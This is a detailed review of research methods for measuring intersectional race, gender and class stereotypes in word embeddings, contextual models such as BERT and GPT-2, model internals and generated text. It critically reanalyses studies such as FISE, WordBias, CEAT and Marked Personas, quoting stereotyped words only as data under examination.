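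The figures for combinations of race and gender also add little to the separate figures for each. Of the traits, 65% fell on the male side and 89% on the white side. If race and gender were independent, white men would get 58% of the traits (0.65 × 0.89) and Black women 4% (0.35 × 0.11). The actual shares are almost the same as these.

The 89% figure is suspicious because it includes both praise and insults. One possible cause is that the list of words for white people includes "American", since psychologists have found that people tend to equate American with white. A trait could therefore count as white because it often appears in text about Americans in general.

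Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other static embeddings, and with contextual representations from BERT that they extracted in three ways. The shares for race and gender vary widely:

| Embedding | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 21% | 10% | 23% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
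| BERT, single words in a sentence | 26% | 61% | 7% | 6% |
| BERT, pooled words in a sentence | 35% | 56% | 2% | 7% |
| BERT, pooled words alone | 27% | 45% | 9% | 19% |

White men have the largest share in all three static embeddings, but Black women have the smallest in only one of them. In the GloVe vectors from Wikipedia, Black women have a larger share than white women. In BERT, white women have the largest share. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT captures unexpected pairings of a powerful group with a less powerful one, though they did not test this. They also say that static embeddings favour rich men over other combinations of gender and class, but in fastText poor men have the largest share, at 32%, and rich men have 23%. White and rich is the only combination with the largest share in all six analyses, ranging from 34% to 69%.

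Changing the word lists had less effect. The preference for men and white people in the results from static embeddings remained when Charlesworth and colleagues cut each list of group words from twelve to four, added more traits, or replaced the traits with nouns or verbs.

### Rich and good, poor and bad

Only five traits fell to rich Black people in the main GloVe embedding, which is too few to describe a stereotype. Charlesworth and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores around their averages, so that the traits spread more evenly over the quadrants. After this step a trait counts as Black if it is closer to the words for Black people than the typical trait is, even if it is closer still to the words for white people. These are the shares of positive traits in the rescaled quadrants:

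| | Rich | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| White | 78% | 26% |
| Black | 69% | 21% |
| Men | 70% | 28% |
| Women | 78% | 18% |

The share of positive traits differs by 42 to 60 percentage points between classes, but by only 5 to 9 between races. With about 25 traits in a quadrant, 9 points is roughly two words. Rich women have a larger share of positive traits than rich men, while poor women have a smaller share than poor men. This doesn't fit Charlesworth and colleagues' summary that combinations with men are more positive, but the gender differences also amount to only two or three words.

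Part of the effect of class may come from the word "poor", which also means "bad". Charlesworth and colleagues recognise the same problem with "black" and "white", which are also colours, but argue that using a list of several words narrows the meaning. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) finds that "poor" became more associated with women and non-white people over time in a collection of historical documents, and suggests this may be because the word's meaning shifted from poverty to pity.

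The traits associated with rich white people were also mostly warm (81%) and competent (78%), although surveys often find that people think of the rich as competent but cold. Charlesworth and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, which they say is more likely to appear in indirect measures. The choice of traits may also explain it, because warmth and competence go together among extremely positive and extremely negative words, and a list of such words can hardly reveal a mixed stereotype. In the results, warmth and competence both nearly match positivity in every quadrant.

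Word frequency may also affect these results. Charlesworth and colleagues found that the traits associated with rich men occur about 10,200 times per billion words of English, and those associated with poor women about 3,000 times. They interpret this as powerful groups being associated with common words, such as "friendly" and "smart", and other groups with less common ones, such as "spiteful". But Valentini and colleagues found a similar pattern in GloVe embeddings trained on shuffled text, where rare words were closer to female words on average, so the gender difference could arise without any stereotype. They did not test race or class.

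### More than two identities

In their supplement, Charlesworth and colleagues extend FISE to race, gender and class together, and report that it has advantages over averaging the group vectors. Charlesworth told Kellogg Insight that researchers could add as many dimensions as they want, but that interpretation becomes "trickier". One difficulty is that each group gets fewer words. Three axes make eight groups, and the five traits associated with rich Black people would have to be divided between men and women.

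Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021) built WordBias, an interactive tool for exploring such associations. It avoids this shortage by searching the 50,000 most frequent words in an embedding. The tool draws one vertical axis each for gender, race, religion, age and wealth, and shows every word as a line that crosses all five. A user who selects the "male" end of one axis and the "Islam" end of another sees the words that score high on both. Users can also add their own axes, such as political orientation.

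Ghai and colleagues tried it on word2vec vectors from Google News. For poor women they found "homelessness", "prostitution" and "uninsured", for Black Muslim men "gun", "thugs" and "bribes", and for young Christian men "brilliant", "heroes" and "fearless". They linked a word to a combination of groups if it ranked in the top quarter of the words on each group's side of an axis. If each side has half of the 50,000 words, its top quarter is 6,250 words. About 98 words would then qualify for any combination of three groups even if the axes were unrelated. They picked the more striking words as examples. They also warn that a word can rank high on an axis even when its score is close to zero.

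The axes can mislead. Each has only two ends, so the tool classifies the word "asian" as white. The age axis uses first names, counting Arthur as a young name and Amy as an old one. Five academics who saw a demonstration thought the tool would be useful for research and teaching, but Ghai and colleagues did not measure how often its associations are right. The tool is better suited to suggesting stereotypes to test than to proving that they exist.

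### Why crossed axes cannot identify an emergent stereotype

FISE and WordBias both treat a subgroup as the overlap of its parent groups, and this removes the information needed to recognise an emergent stereotype. Take two invented words and suppose that their similarity to each subgroup could be measured directly:

| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive word | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
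| Emergent word | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The additive word is fairly close to Black men and to white women, and closest to Black women, who belong to both parent groups. The emergent word is close to Black women only. If a parent group's score is the average of its two subgroups, the additive word scores 0.325 for Black people and 0.175 for white people, a difference of 0.15. The emergent word scores 0.25 and 0.10, which is also a difference of 0.15. The gender differences are 0.15 for both words as well, so they land on exactly the same point. What separates them is whether the gap between women and men is larger among Black people than among white people:

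(Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men)

This is 0 for the additive word and 0.30 for the emergent one. It can't be recovered from the two coordinates, because they are averages over the subgroups.

In real text, a parent group's words do not represent its subgroups equally, so an emergent word may not fall in the right quadrant. Ghai and colleagues acknowledge this, citing hair weaves, which people associate with Black women but not strongly with Black people or women in general. They suggest adding a method such as EIBD.

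Charlesworth and colleagues concede that crossing two separate axes may be the wrong approach if intersectionality is more than the sum of its parts. They defend it by noting that static embeddings and BERT gave broadly similar results, even though their BERT sentences named all three identities at once, as in "This is a rich Black man". But the two methods' results for race and gender were not very similar. The researchers also calculated a trait's class score from BERT by averaging the gap between rich and poor across Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This discards the differences between subgroups, as the static method does, so agreement between the two could not show that either detects effects beyond the sum of the parts. Comparing the four gaps before averaging them would be a better test.

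*At the Crossroads of Social Groups*, a 2023 conference abstract by the same team (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues), reported that a new formula for static embeddings had revealed content for groups such as rich women that was absent for women or rich people alone. In their 2024 paper, the team were more cautious and left such emergent content to future research.

How much this matters depends on the kind of stereotype. Heiserman's *Intersectional complexity in stereotype content* measured stereotypes of 360 combinations of gender, sexuality, age, ethnicity and class in an experiment with 1,762 people. Adding up the separate effects of the five identities explained most of the variation in perceived competence but only about a third of the variation in perceived warmth. Crossed axes might therefore capture stereotypes about competence fairly well but miss much of what people believe about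 warmth.

A vector built from separate race and gender vectors doesn't capture what is specific to a subgroup. Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, represent combinations of gender and race by adding two word vectors or joining them end to end. But a word's dot product with "Black" + "woman" equals its dot product with "Black" plus its dot product with "woman", so the sum contains nothing specific to Black women. Kocadag and colleagues also note that researchers still have no agreed measure of intersectional bias in static embeddings.

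Historical research instead compares the subgroups directly. *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (2025) describes a study of narratives from the nineteenth-century American South, in which embeddings separated people by race in the economic and cultural spheres and by gender in the domestic sphere. The texts gave Black men more authority than white women. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* instead measured how much more often words occur together than chance would predict. "Pretty" and "beautiful" leaned towards white rather than non-white women, "lovely" did not, and "elderly" leaned strongly towards non-white women. Direct comparisons can in principle distinguish emergent words from additive ones, but they need enough text about each subgroup. Valentini and colleagues point out that the co-occurrence measure becomes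 noisy for rare words.

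## Subgroup bias in context-dependent representations

Because a language model gives the name "Keisha" a different vector in each sentence, researchers have to decide which vectors to compare. Some put every name into the same few short sentences. Others draw sentences at random from real text, or measure how a label such as "Black" changes the vector of a neighbouring word. The results depend heavily on this choice. Most of them come from models released in 2018 and 2019.

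### Template sentences and the "angry Black woman"

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues extended WEAT to sentences. They put each name and attribute into templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie", "Adam is there" and "They are evil", which convey as little as possible beyond the word itself. A model turns each sentence into one vector, and the test compares these vectors as WEAT compares word vectors. The researchers tested seven systems, including the 2018 language models BERT, ELMo and OpenAI's GPT.

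One of their tests concerned the common American stereotype of Black women as loud, angry and imposing. It compared 15 names of white women, such as Molly and Claire, with 15 names of Black women, such as Ebony and Shanice. The attributes were 18 words for the stereotype, including "shrill", "argumentative" and "sassy", and 18 rough opposites, such as "quiet", "agreeable" and "demure". One of the researchers chose the opposites with the help of an online thesaurus.

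With template sentences, the effect size was 0.62 for averaged GloVe vectors. It was 0.98 for InferSent and 1.05 for GenSen, both of which were built to encode sentences. ELMo's effect size was 0.52, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the large number of tests. The effect sizes for GPT and BERT were slightly below zero.

May and colleagues warn against concluding from these numbers that the newer models no longer have the stereotype, because the test can detect a bias but can't show that a model has none. Some of their other results also made little sense. A test of whether a model links mathematics with men and the arts with women should give similar results if science replaces mathematics, but in BERT the p-value was 0.00001 for one version and 0.14 for the other. They suspect that the templates carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure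 for these models.

The "angry Black woman" test also includes no men, so it can't distinguish a stereotype about Black women from one about all Black people.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, did include men. They kept the templates but used the vector of the name within the sentence, since the rest of the sentence can blur a vector for the whole. They then compared the names of four subgroups in pairs, with pleasant and unpleasant words as the attributes. A positive number means that the first group's names lie closer to the pleasant words:

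| Names compared | BERT, base | BERT, large | GPT | GPT-2, small | GPT-2, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | −0.59 | 0.50 | −0.27 | −0.31 | −0.03 |
| White men and Black men | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.11 | −0.56 | −0.49 |
| White men and Black women | 0.42 | 0.26 | 1.26 | −0.43 | 0.16 |
| White women and Black women | 0.98 | −0.12 | 1.45 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Black men and Black women | −0.43 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −0.23 |

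Tan and Celis conclude that Black women face more bias than white women or Black men do. They base this on the significant results for all types of vector, including those for whole sentences and for names without a sentence. The name vectors in the table give this conclusion little support. In both versions of BERT, the gap between white men and Black women is smaller than the gap between white men and Black men. In the base version, women's names of both races lie closer to the pleasant words than men's names do, so gender partly offsets race for Black women. The base version is the only model in which the subgroup tests were significant more often than the race tests, at 71% against 58%. In the medium GPT-2, the shares were 10% and 42%.

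They also report that none of the negative effect sizes was significant. WEAT's permutation test cannot show a negative effect to be significant, because it counts only permuted scores above the observed score, which puts the p-value of a strongly negative score near 1.

Results depended heavily on small technical choices. Tan and Celis found 93 cases in which the name vector, the sentence vector or both gave a significant result, and the two agreed in only 35 of them. On the "angry Black woman" test with GPT's sentence vectors, May and colleagues got −0.07, while Tan and Celis, who ran a different software version of the model, got −0.82.

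### Ten thousand samples of real sentences

A handful of templates covers only a tiny part of the contexts in which a name can occur. Guo and Caliskan therefore replaced them with sentences that people had written. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works as follows:

1. Collect sentences containing the test's names and attributes from 500 million comments posted on Reddit in 2014.
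2. Run the sentences through the model and store the vector of the name or attribute in each.
3. Pick one stored vector at random for every word and calculate the WEAT effect size.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.
5. Combine the 10,000 effect sizes into a weighted average.

The last step uses a random-effects model, a method for combining separate studies whose true effects may differ. Here each random choice of sentences plays the part of a study. The combined effect size is:

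CES = (v₁ES₁ + v₂ES₂ + … + v_N ES_N) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N), where v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²)

ES_i is the effect size in sample i, V_i is the variance within that sample, and σ² is the variance between samples. A noisy sample has a large V_i, so it gets less weight.

The weights may make little difference in practice. For V_i, Guo and Caliskan use the variance of the words' association scores, which are differences between cosines and so tend to be small. If these scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, then V_i is 0.0025 and σ² is 0.09. The weights then depend almost entirely on σ², which is the same for every sample, so the combined effect size would be close to a plain average.

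Guo and Caliskan ran four subgroup tests with this method, on ELMo, BERT, GPT and the small version of GPT-2. Each compares the names of a subgroup with those of white men. The attributes are words from the survey by Ghavami and Peplau, either the subgroup's whole stereotype or only its emergent part, set against words for white men. These are the results, with six tests of race and gender for comparison:

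| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, whole stereotype | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Black women, emergent part | 1.25 | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| Mexican American women, whole stereotype | 1.31 | 0.68 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mexican American women, emergent part | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |
| Race, pleasant and unpleasant words (first test) | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
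| Race, pleasant and unpleasant words (second test) | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| Race, pleasant and unpleasant words (third test) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| Gender, career and family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Gender, mathematics and arts | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Gender, science and arts | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

ELMo and BERT reproduce the stereotypes of both subgroups. In GPT-2, the direction of the bias depends on which words the test includes. For example, GPT-2 places the names of Mexican American women closer to their full stereotype than it places white men's names, but further from the emergent part of that stereotype, meaning the attributes not associated with Mexican Americans or women in general.

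### Whether subgroup bias is the largest

Guo and Caliskan conclude that bias against people who belong to several minority groups is largest in all four models, but their table contradicts this for GPT and BERT. In GPT, all three gender tests have larger effects than any subgroup test. In BERT, the career test has an effect of 0.92, and the largest subgroup effect is 0.86. The claim holds for GPT-2, but only by 0.38 to 0.36. When Guo and Caliskan repeated the tests with the same sentences for every model, the order reversed in BERT and GPT-2, while GPT's largest effect was still in a gender test. ELMo is the only model in which a subgroup test had a larger effect than every race and gender test both times.

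The comparison with race is also uneven. The race tests use pleasant and unpleasant words, which are not specific to any group, while the subgroup tests use words that survey participants picked as typical of the groups being tested, such as "ghetto" for Black women and "rich" for white men. An embedding that contains any stereotypes should score higher on such words, even if it is no more biased against Black women than against Black men.

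Guo and Caliskan's appendix allows a fairer comparison, because it tests every pair of subgroups on the same attributes. With pleasant and unpleasant words, a positive number means that white men's names lie closer to the pleasant ones:

| White men compared with | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | −0.49 | −0.33 | −0.01 | −0.53 |
| Black men | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
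| Black women | −0.35 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Mexican American men | −0.15 | 0.42 | −0.17 | −0.20 |
| Mexican American women | −0.82 | −0.19 | −0.34 | −0.60 |

Here the pattern is nearly the opposite. Black women's names are closer to pleasant words than white men's names in three of the four models, and closer than Black men's names in all four. Mexican American women's names are also closer to pleasant words than white men's names in all four. These results don't show that the models are unbiased, since a pleasant stereotype can still confine a group. Which group fares worst also depends on the attributes tested. With career and family words, white men's names are closer to careers than Black women's names in every model. In ELMo that gap is 1.10, almost the same as the 1.15 between white men and white women, so gender seems to account for most of it.

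Guo and Caliskan also rank the models, with ELMo as the most biased and GPT-2 as the least. They suggest that GPT-2's vectors adapt so closely to each sentence that general stereotypes fade. But GPT-2 also did badly on tests unrelated to people. It put weapons closer to pleasant words than it put musical instruments (−0.27), and its score for flowers and insects was only 0.14, compared with about 1 or more in the other three models. Since the test barely detects the common preference for flowers over insects in GPT-2, a low score for racial bias is weak evidence that the model is less biased.

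### What a p-value means when samples are free

Almost all the CEAT results are significant, many with p-values below 10^-30, even where the effect size is as small as 0.07. The reason lies in how the test calculates its standard error, the expected random error in the combined effect size:

SE = 1 / √(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)

Each new sample adds another weight to the sum, so the standard error shrinks as N grows. Suppose every weight is 4 and the combined effect size is 0.02. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 0.016 and the p-value is 0.21. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.005 and the p-value is 0.00006. The model, the names and the effect size are the same in both cases, so the p-value falls only because the researcher drew more samples.

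This happened in Guo and Caliskan's own results. With 1,000 samples, GPT-2's effect size for the emergent stereotype of Black women was 0.03, with a p-value of 0.26. With 10,000 samples the effect was even smaller, at 0.02, but the p-value was below 0.01. Five tests became significant in this way. (Guo and Caliskan's text says that two of the five are GPT-2's tests on Mexican American women, but in their tables it is the two on Black women that change.)

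A small p-value in CEAT shows that the average effect over Reddit sentences is probably not exactly zero for these particular names and attributes. It doesn't show that another dozen names would give a similar result, because all 10,000 samples use the same names. The samples also don't always provide new evidence, because the method reuses a word's vectors when the word occurs in fewer than 10,000 sentences. This is most likely to happen with rare names. The size of the effect and its spread across sentences are more informative than the p-value.

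### Whether "woman" is white and "Black" is male

All the tests so far need a list of attributes. Without one, Lepori (2020) asked in *Unequal Representations* whether Black women's names are as close to words for women as white women's names are, and whether they are as close to words for Black people as Black men's names are. The survey by Ghavami and Peplau suggests that, in people's minds, the answer to both questions is no.

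Lepori used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares patterns of distances. For example, the distances between "Aisha", "Emily" and "woman" can be compared with two idealised patterns. In the first, "Aisha" and "woman" are identical and "Emily" is far from both. The second swaps the two names. If the real distances are 0.9 between "Aisha" and "woman", 0.6 between "Emily" and "woman", and 0.8 between the two names, they resemble the second pattern more, so "woman" is closer to the white name in the embedding.

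The real analysis used ten names from each of two groups and ten words for the concept, which makes 435 pairs. Lepori measured how well the ranking of their distances correlates with each idealised pattern, and averaged the fit over 100 random selections of items:

| Embedding | Concept | Groups compared | Fit if the first group has the concept | Fit if the second group has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
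| GloVe, names | Female | Black women, white women | 0.091 | 0.669 |
| GloVe, names | Female | Black women, Black men | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| GloVe, names | Black | Black women, Black men | 0.174 | 0.298 |
| BERT, names | Female | Black women, Black men | 0.116 | 0.323 |
| BERT, names | Female | White women, white men | 0.373 | 0.020 |
| BERT, phrases | Female | Black women, white women | 0.050 | 0.110 |
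| BERT, phrases | Black | Black women, Black men | 0.253 | 0.289 |

In GloVe, words for women are associated far more strongly with white women's names than with Black women's, and words for Black people somewhat more strongly with Black men's names than with Black women's. In BERT, words for women are associated more strongly with Black men's names than with Black women's, a problem that does not occur with white names. Lepori concluded that BERT's vectors for Black women's names contain too little information, and switched to phrases such as "the Black woman is here". The differences for phrases are in the same direction but small. All of them are significant, but as with CEAT, Lepori chose the number of random selections, which affects significance.

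The rarity of some names could explain part of the large gap in GloVe. The two idealised patterns differ only in the distances between the names and the concept words, so the result depends on which names lie closer to words such as "woman". Those words are common, as are names such as Emily. Embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words, which would keep rare names such as Lakisha away from "woman" even without a stereotype. The test of the concept "Black" also has a problem. Its word list consists of "Black", "Africa" and the names of ten countries, and men's names may simply appear more often in news about those countries.

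Jiang and Fellbaum (2020), in *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, studied the same question using directions in BERT's vector space. They took 13 names for each of four subgroups and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. Across all the names, the first direction mostly separated Black names from white ones. The second cleanly separated white men's names from white women's, but Black women's and Black men's names overlapped near its middle.

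If gender were independent of race in BERT, the direction from men's to women's names would be about the same for both races. Jiang and Fellbaum compared directions with cosine similarity:

| First direction | Second direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from pronouns | Gender, from white names | 0.50 |
| Gender, from pronouns | Gender, from Black names | −0.03 |
| Gender, from white names | Gender, from Black names | −0.02 |
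| Race, from women's names | Race, from men's names | 0.55 |

The direction from "he" to "she" is fairly close to the direction from white men's names to white women's names, but it seems unrelated to gender in Black names. When Jiang and Fellbaum placed all the names along the pronoun direction, Black women's names did not line up with "she". They describe this as intersectional invisibility, in which a group is overlooked because it is typical of neither of the larger groups it belongs to.

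The cosines near zero are weaker evidence than they look. Principal component analysis finds the directions of greatest variation, and among Black names neither of the first two separated men from women. The "gender direction" for Black names is therefore mislabelled, and any unrelated direction would have a cosine near zero with the pronouns. A better test would have been to subtract the average vector of Black men's names from that of Black women's and compare the result with the pronouns. The overlap between the names is more convincing, and it agrees with Lepori's finding that BERT fails to treat Black women's names as female.

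### What a name stands for

Both findings could reflect the names used in the tests rather than how the models represent Black women. BERT and the GPT models have a fixed vocabulary and split any word outside it into pieces, each with its own vector. Common names such as Emily are more likely to be in the vocabulary than rare ones such as Latisha, so a test may compare whole names with fragments.

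When a model splits a name into pieces, Tan and Celis used the vector of the first piece, and Guo and Caliskan used the last. The choice matters for GPT because it reads from left to right and calculates each piece's vector from that piece and the text before it. If GPT split Latisha, Latonya and Latoya so that each began with the piece "Lat", the first piece would have the same vector for all three in the template "This is …", and the test would effectively have one name instead of three. ELMo avoids splitting names by reading words letter by letter, but Tan and Celis suspect that this loses the stereotypes attached to unfamiliar names, which would explain ELMo's low scores in their tests.

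Names also signal more than race and gender. Lepori cites 2017 research by S. Michael Gaddis, who found that how Black a name seems to people is related to other things, such as education. A test that compares Latoya with Emily may therefore measure class bias as well as racial bias. "Black names" are also not a uniform category, and they only loosely reflect real naming habits. Names reveal little or nothing about many other identities, including disability, sexual orientation and whether someone is transgender.

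Instead of using names, a test can state the identity outright, because a language model can process phrases such as "Black woman". This can greatly change the result. In Tan and Celis's test of race with pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT scored 1.05 with names but −0.20 with group terms such as "European American", and the medium GPT-2 scored 1.22 and −0.06. May and colleagues also found significant bias more often with names. These tests don't show whether group terms hide a bias that appears when a model has to infer race, or whether names add effects of rarity and class.

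### Stating the identity outright

In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) avoided the problem of word pieces. They generated sentences that list several identities and end in the word "person", then measured only the vector of "person". Since that word is the same in every sentence, any difference in its vector must come from the labels before it.

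Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues also replaced cosine similarity, because the top layers of many language models contain a few very large numbers that have little to do with meaning and can dominate the cosine. They trained a classifier to separate pleasant from unpleasant words and used the direction it learned as a scale. To check the scale, they compared the scores of ordinary words with people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. In the top layer of GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3, the correlation was 0.56 with cosine similarity and 0.81 with the learned direction. This supports the suspicion that cosine tests underestimated the associations in GPT-2.

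Across five models, the largest average effects were 0.60 for "cisgender" versus "transgender", 0.48 for "affluent" versus "destitute" and 0.42 for "heterosexual" versus "homosexual". Among the most unpleasant 10% of sentences in GPT-Neo, more than 99% contained "homosexual" and more than 93% contained "transgender". Some of this may come from the choice of words, since "destitute" is itself an unpleasant word and "homosexual" sounds more clinical than "gay".

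Every sentence describes a combination of identities, but each of these figures is about only one. The effect of 0.60 for "transgender" is an average over all the other labels, so it doesn't show whether the effect is stronger for poor transgender people, for example. The 99% figure suggests that one label can determine the score almost regardless of the others, which is the dominated pattern rather than the emergent one.

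In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) tested emergence directly and compared the models with people. They asked Americans how society views 25 groups on 16 scales, such as from "cold" to "warm". They ranked the same associations in BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, using several measures. A version of CEAT adapted to single groups barely agreed with the human ratings in RoBERTa (a rank correlation of 0.02) and agreed weakly in BERT (0.11). The highest correlation was 0.20, for RoBERTa with a new measure based on how much the model's last layer would have to change before it predicted a given trait.

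With that measure, Cao and colleagues scored pairs of identities such as "Catholic teenager". A trait counted as emergent if its score for the pair was well above its score for either identity alone:

emergence = S(pair) − max(S(first identity), S(second identity))

They compared the results with Ghavami and Peplau's survey, after sorting its traits into broad categories. Of the associations the method flagged, 83% matched the survey, compared with 72% for random guessing. The method found 65% of the survey's associations, compared with 50% for guessing, so it did better than chance, but not by much. Some of the top results also look like artefacts. In RoBERTa, mechanics of nearly every nationality came out as trustworthy and likeable, because the word "mechanic" alone scored low on those traits and adding any nationality raised it to about average.

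Cao and colleagues found that age or political party usually dominated a pair of identities, while race tended to be dominated. Jiang and Fellbaum, in contrast, found that race outweighed gender. The two results may not conflict, because Jiang and Fellbaum studied names in BERT and Cao and colleagues studied labels in RoBERTa.

### Inside newer models

Since 2025, researchers have moved from association tests to probes, small classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal vectors. If a probe can tell from the vectors which racial group a text is about, the model has represented that group in some form. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained probes on three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Given statements about four racial and ethnic groups, the probes identified the right group about 75% of the time. Hu and colleagues then looked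 for neurons, the units that make up each layer, whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe.

Their results bear on the choice between names and labels. Notes about hospital patients sometimes label race directly and sometimes only hint at it, such as through a country of origin or the need for an interpreter. Labels and hints activated neurons with different associations. For Black patients, labels were linked with words such as "African" and "black", and hints with "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For white patients, hints were linked with "Russia" and "Moscow". Labels and hints are therefore not interchangeable, even when they refer to the same group. Reversing the effect of the selected neurons changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias, so the information is probably spread over many more neurons.

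Hu and colleagues did not examine combinations of race and gender. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, another study from 2026, is about gender alone. It used probes on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Most probes could predict from the vectors behind that reasoning whether the model would pick a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". The few that failed were all in the earliest layers.

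*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) built sentence pairs that could be used for a subgroup test. Its 340 pairs about race, made for GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B, differ only in a label, such as "White woman" and "Black woman". The nouns after the label include "man", "woman", "student" and "worker", but the paper groups them all into one racial contrast. Separating the pairs by noun would show whether changing "White" to "Black" has a different effect on "woman" than on "man", a comparison the "angry Black woman" test lacked.

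Probes and association tests both require access to a model's internal vectors. Guo and Caliskan had to leave GPT-3 out of their tests because their interface to the model did not provide any vectors.

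## Stereotypes in text that language models write

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the internal vectors of their leading models, but outside researchers can still study the text the models write. This text is also what users see. A bias in a model's vectors may not appear in its text, especially since developers train models to avoid openly racist or sexist statements.

Most of these studies ask a model to describe a person from a certain group, sort words between two groups, or answer a question about two people when the right answer is "unknown".

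### Describing a person

Kirk and colleagues (2021) studied which occupations GPT-2 gives to people from different subgroups. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for open-ended descriptions, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five ethnic groups with three genders (men, women and nonbinary people) to get 15 subgroups. For each subgroup, they used six prompts and collected 15 answers to each from both models. This gave them 90 descriptions per subgroup from each model, or 2,700 in all.

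GPT-4 describes a white man as having pale skin that reddens if he is careless with his sunscreen. The Asian woman it describes has almond-shaped eyes and a petite frame, and moves through life without drawing attention. In its description of a nonbinary person from the Middle East, the person wears eyeliner as "a nod to ancient Egyptian royalty" and has hair that moves like desert sand.

To find such patterns without a list of stereotypes, Cheng and colleagues used the linguistic idea of markedness. A group is unmarked if people treat it as the default and seldom name it. American texts, for example, tend to mention race only when someone is not white. Cheng and colleagues therefore took white people and men as the unmarked groups and looked for the words that set each subgroup apart from both:

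1. Count how often each word occurs in the descriptions of the subgroup, of white people and of men.
2. Calculate a z-score for the difference between the subgroup and white people.
3. Do the same for the subgroup and men.
4. Keep the words with a z-score above 1.96 in both comparisons.

Leaving out one correction, the z-score is:

z = (ln(odds of the word in the subgroup) − ln(odds in the unmarked group)) / √(1/count in the subgroup + 1/count in the unmarked group)

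Suppose "resilience" appears 40 times in 10,000 words about Black women and 10 times in 10,000 words about white people. The odds ratio is about 4, and its logarithm is 1.39. Dividing that by √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35 gives a z-score of 3.9, so the word passes. With only 1,000 words about each group and counts of 4 and 1, the ratio would be the same, but the z-score would be 1.2 and the word would fail. The correction adds a little to every count, depending on how common the word is in the other descriptions, so that rare words don't get extreme scores.

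A word can be marked without being an emergent stereotype. Suppose GPT-4 used "melanin" in every description of a Black person and in no others. The word would appear in every description of a Black woman, in no description of a white person and, if the men came from all five ethnic groups in equal numbers, in a fifth of the descriptions of men. Both comparisons would mark the word as distinctive of Black women, although it applies to Black people in general. To find words specific to Black women, the method would have to compare their descriptions with those of Black men and of white women.

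Many of the marked words are compliments. GPT-4 described one Black woman as having eyes that sparkle with "strength and resilience" and hair inherited from generations of strong Black women. But calling someone resilient implies that they have come through hardship. If a model often uses the word for Black women and seldom for white men, it presents hardship as part of being a Black woman. Cheng and colleagues make a related point about "independent", which contradicts the stereotype that women are dependent. Because the models used the word only for women, they still presented independence as unusual in women.

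Older word lists miss these stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' descriptions with texts by Black and white Americans, who had answered the same prompts by describing themselves either as they were or as if they were of a different race. The models used more words from Ghavami and Peplau's lists than the people did, but only words that seem positive, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy", "violent" or "ghetto". GPT-3.5 used words from the list for Black people more often when it described white people than when it described Black people.

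Cheng and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise a group from its descriptions after they had removed all explicit mentions of race and gender. The average accuracy was 96% for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that has to pick out one of 15 equally large subgroups is right 93% of the time if it always answers "no". (The averages also include classifiers for race or gender alone, for which always answering "no" works less well.)

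### How much depends on the prompt

Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences between their six prompts, but all six named the group outright. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied how the prompt identified the group. They tested 15 subgroups on five open models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, using nine types of prompt. They identified the person by a label ("a Hispanic woman"), by a category and a label ("a person of gender 'female'") or by a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"), and told the model to be the person, think of the person, or continue an interview with the person.

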